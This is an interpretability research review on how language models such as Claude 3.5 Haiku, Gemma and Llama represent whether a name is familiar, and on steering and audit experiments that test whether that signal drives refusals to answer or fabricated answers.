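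### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a more detailed mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's activations down into features, which are similar to latents, and traced which features contributed to its next word.

Haiku doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin. When asked which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. These seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question, and features for unfamiliar names activated them further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed both the "can't answer" and the unfamiliar-name features, and Haiku answered "Basketball". On this account, the model refuses by default, so an unfamiliar name doesn't have to trigger the refusal.

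Interventions on Haiku's features mostly suggested that the model uses this signal. Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku refuse the Jordan question, and the interesting effects required intervention strengths far above the features' ordinary activations. The researchers also chose cases where their method worked, so a handful of prompts can't show how often the model behaves this way.

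The mechanism also suggests how a familiar name can lead to a wrong answer, since recognising the name can lift the refusal even if the model lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. Several of the known-person and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku refused instead. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. A familiarity probe would presumably score Karpathy's name high even though the model answers the question wrongly.

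The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* ran a related test on base Gemma 2 2B, which has no default refusal. It took 4,697 features that are active for "Michael Jordan" but not for "Michael Batkin" and added them to the Batkin prompt. At twice their normal strength, the probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 12.5%, but at five times it fell to 1.6%. Many of these features probably encode facts about Jordan, so the rise can't be attributed to familiarity alone. Switching the same features off for Jordan cut the probability of "basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%, but switching off the same number of random features lowered it about as much.

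### Replacing large pushes with natural values

In both Gemma and Claude, the interventions pushed features far beyond their usual range. *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, an audit from October 2026, tests how much of their effect remains when the interventions stay within that range. It examines the two latents from Gemma 2 2B in the chat version of the model, using new questions and having OpenAI's GPT-5.6 judge whether each response gave an answer.

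The earlier findings held up. On 800 test entities, the known latent separated known from unknown with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown latent with 0.745. Steering with the unknown latent at a strength of 400 raised the refusal rate from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities, and from 33% to 80% on the 100 of those about players. Counting refusals with the original phrase search would have given 92% overall instead of 79%, so the near-universal refusal in the first study was partly due to how it counted refusals.

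The researchers then set the unknown latent to chosen values at only the last token of the name. Its median there was 4.8 and its maximum was 31.7. The published steering raises it to about 118, almost four times that maximum. Setting it to 15.5, near the 95th percentile, changed the refusal rate by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2), while setting it to about 118 raised the rate by 12 points.

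Even that is only about a quarter of the 46 points that the published steering produced, which differs mainly in that it also changes the tokens after the name. Most of the published steering's effect on refusal therefore seems to come from tokens close to the answer, where the direction may just push the model towards refusal wording.

This objection applies less to the attention results. Those experiments used a strength of 100 in Gemma, which by the audit's measurements would move the unknown latent by about 28 units. That is near the top of the latent's natural range but not far outside it.

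### What counts as use

The audit measures an effect as a share of a natural difference. The researchers matched 148 known entities with unknown ones of the same type. Gemma declined to answer 45 of the questions about known entities and 86 of those about unknown ones, a difference of 27.7 percentage points. They then copied values between the partners in three ways:

- *Installation* copies the value from the unknown name to the known one. If refusals on known names rise to the level for unknown names, the result is 1.
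- *Removal* copies the value from the known name to the unknown one, and measures how much of the difference disappears.
- *Rescue* makes an unknown name look more familiar at an earlier layer, which lowers refusals, then restores the original value at a later layer and measures how much of the drop reverses.

Installing a value shows whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. The audit measures how much the model uses the representation by the larger of the removal and rescue effects.

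Installing the unknown latent's value raised refusals on known names by 3.4 points, a net change of five questions. Dividing 3.4 by 27.7 gives 0.12. The researchers ran the same tests on a direction from the average activation for known entities to the average for unknown ones. They fitted it on other entities, at the last name token in layer 15, in Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. This direction is much closer to an ordinary linear probe than a single latent is. The table gives each share with its 95% interval:

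| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown latent, Gemma | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | not run |
| Known latent, Gemma | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | not run |
| Average-difference direction, Gemma | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Average-difference direction, Llama | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |

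No result for either latent is clearly different from zero, but the intervals are wide enough that a latent could account for about a third of the difference.

A second test of the known latent gave a similar result. Using an entity's common name instead of a rare alias, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* instead of "BFP4F", raised accuracy by 11.2 points over 500 pairs. Copying the whole residual stream vector from the common name to the alias recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the latent's value recovered none. The answer therefore depends on the vector at the name, but this latent accounts for almost none of that effect.

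A null result is informative only if the method can detect an effect, so the researchers included a positive control. They fitted a direction on prompts that told Gemma either to answer or to refuse. Setting the activation along this direction to its average for the "refuse" prompts raised refusals by 29 points on 100 new prompts. However, the control intervenes at the last prompt token, which is much closer to the answer than the name is. It shows that a naturally occurring value at one token can change behaviour, but not that the test would detect a signal that passes through many later steps.

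The control also shows that removing a direction at one token can miss much of its effect. Removing the direction at a single layer and token lowered refusals by 5 or 6 points, depending on the method, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45 points. Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown latent's direction everywhere. The audit doesn't repeat that test, so their result is still some evidence that Gemma's refusals depend on that direction, perhaps at tokens after the name.

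The audit leaves intact only the earlier claims that the two latents detect familiarity and can force a refusal when steered strongly enough. It gives little reason to think that either latent's activation at the name normally determines whether Gemma refuses.

The best evidence so far that a probe-like direction matters at natural values comes from the wider familiarity signal, though the test used entities of mixed types. In Llama, giving a known name its unknown partner's value along a single direction raised refusals from 30% to 70%, close to the 75% for unknown names. The reverse edit lowered refusals for unknown names only from 75% to 72%. Llama may answer only when the name is familiar and it has retrieved a fact. If so, making a known name look unfamiliar would be enough to stop the answer, but making an unknown name look familiar would not supply the missing fact. This explanation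 can't be general, because Gemma shows the opposite pattern.

### A dose-response curve for Polish athletes

The clearest steering result for people comes from Brzezinka's second Polish study. It uses Gemma 4 12B, which often declines to answer, and the 126 athletes from the first study. The direction $d$ runs from the average activation for obscure and invented athletes to the average for famous ones, at layer 30 of 48. During generation, Brzezinka added it at every token:

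$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \, \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{3840}} \, d$$

The vector $h$ has 3,840 entries and $d$ has length 1, so the added vector is 13% as long as $h$ at $\alpha = 8$ and 39% as long at $\alpha = -24$. These added vectors are much smaller than the ones in Gemma 2, though they apply to every token.

| Athletes | Refusals without steering | Towards familiar ($\alpha = 8$) | Towards unfamiliar ($\alpha = -24$) |
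|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | not given |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not given |

Refusals changed steadily in both directions across 13 strengths. When the model stopped refusing, it wrote fluent biographies of unknown people, including people who don't exist.

Brzezinka also added random directions of the same length. These never produced a refusal, but at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, every output was gibberish or otherwise broken. This rules out that any change of that size causes refusals. It doesn't show that familiarity is what matters, because a model that can't produce coherent text couldn't refuse anyway. A direction with another clear meaning, such as athlete versus musician, would be a better control if it left the text intact.

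Without steering, a measure of activation concentration ranked the seven famous athletes that Gemma refused to describe below most of the other famous athletes (AUROC 0.955). Among obscure and invented athletes, familiarity barely predicted refusals (AUROC about 0.6), yet steering along the familiarity direction still controlled those refusals completely. Unfamiliar names probably differ too little in familiarity for the natural variation to matter.

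Brzezinka fitted a separate refusal direction at layer 44. Pushing activations against it cut refusals on unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%, but pushing along it had no effect for famous ones. The refusal direction is nearly perpendicular to the familiarity direction, so the familiarity direction isn't just a refusal direction. The order of the layers is consistent with the model encoding familiarity first and computing whether to refuse later.

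The experiment has two main weaknesses. First, Brzezinka built the familiarity direction and tested steering with it on the same 126 athletes. The direction separates athletes left out of its construction about as well as the others, but Brzezinka didn't repeat the steering on them. Second, Brzezinka added the direction at every token, including those of the answer, so we can't tell whether the signal at the end of the prompt would have been enough. Brzezinka also points out that the study shows what the direction can do when steered but doesn't establish what it does without steering.

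### A perfect detector that steers the wrong way

A signal can distinguish real from invented things without steering the model as intended. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, Galeone and colleagues built a direction in much the same way, from the difference between average activations for real and invented things. It separated the two perfectly, but when they added it to make the model more cautious, the model refused less and fabricated more. Strengthening a single latent that fired on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones had no effect on refusals, even at 50 times its normal strength.

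Few of Galeone and colleagues' questions concern people, though an appendix lists ten invented people, including "Dr. Fenwick Hartley". The choice of questions may explain the conflict with Brzezinka's result. Brzezinka used the same question for every athlete, so only the name could affect the average difference. Galeone and colleagues' questions varied in wording and topic, and they suspect that their direction picked up the structure of the prompts.

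Galeone and colleagues also built directions from the words that tend to open a reply. One points towards cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and away from confident ones such as "The", and another points towards refusals. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.12 in Gemma and between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. They treat this small, consistent value as a sign of the gap between detecting and acting.

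It is more likely a product of the word lists. "I" counts in favour of both directions, "The" counts against both, and "It" counts for one and against the other. If the vectors for different words were unrelated and equally long, the overlap alone would give a cosine of

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.5}} \approx 0.11$$

The steering results don't depend on this number. A mixture of the two word-based directions, mostly the cautious one, raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones. Only one of 55 questions about real things went wrong as a result. The same steering had less effect on Gemma 2 9B, where Ferrando and colleagues had also found weaker effects. But Gemma 4 12B responded fully to Brzezinka's direction, so size alone doesn't determine whether steering works.

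### What this means for a probe score

A probe score can be useful for predicting errors even if the model doesn't use the signal the probe reads, as long as the score is accurate on new names. But in that case the model's behaviour can change while the score stays the same, as happened with KEEN after fine-tuning.

A low score does not explain a refusal either. When Llama declines to say where an obscure footballer was born, the audit suggests that giving the name a familiar value along the familiarity direction at that token would usually leave the refusal in place, though the name's original value may have contributed to it.

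The probe's weights are also a poor guide to where an intervention would work. Galeone and colleagues found two directions that both separated real from invented things almost perfectly, so AUROC couldn't distinguish them, but the cosine between them was only 0.11 and steering along them had opposite effects.

Researchers could test this more directly by training a probe on one set of people and intervening on another. They would give each person in the second set the probe score of a matched partner, only at the last name token, and count both refusals and correct answers. The audit comes closest to this test, but its pairs mix people with films, cities and songs, and it counts only refusals. Brzezinka's athletes would suit the test, and their names are already public.
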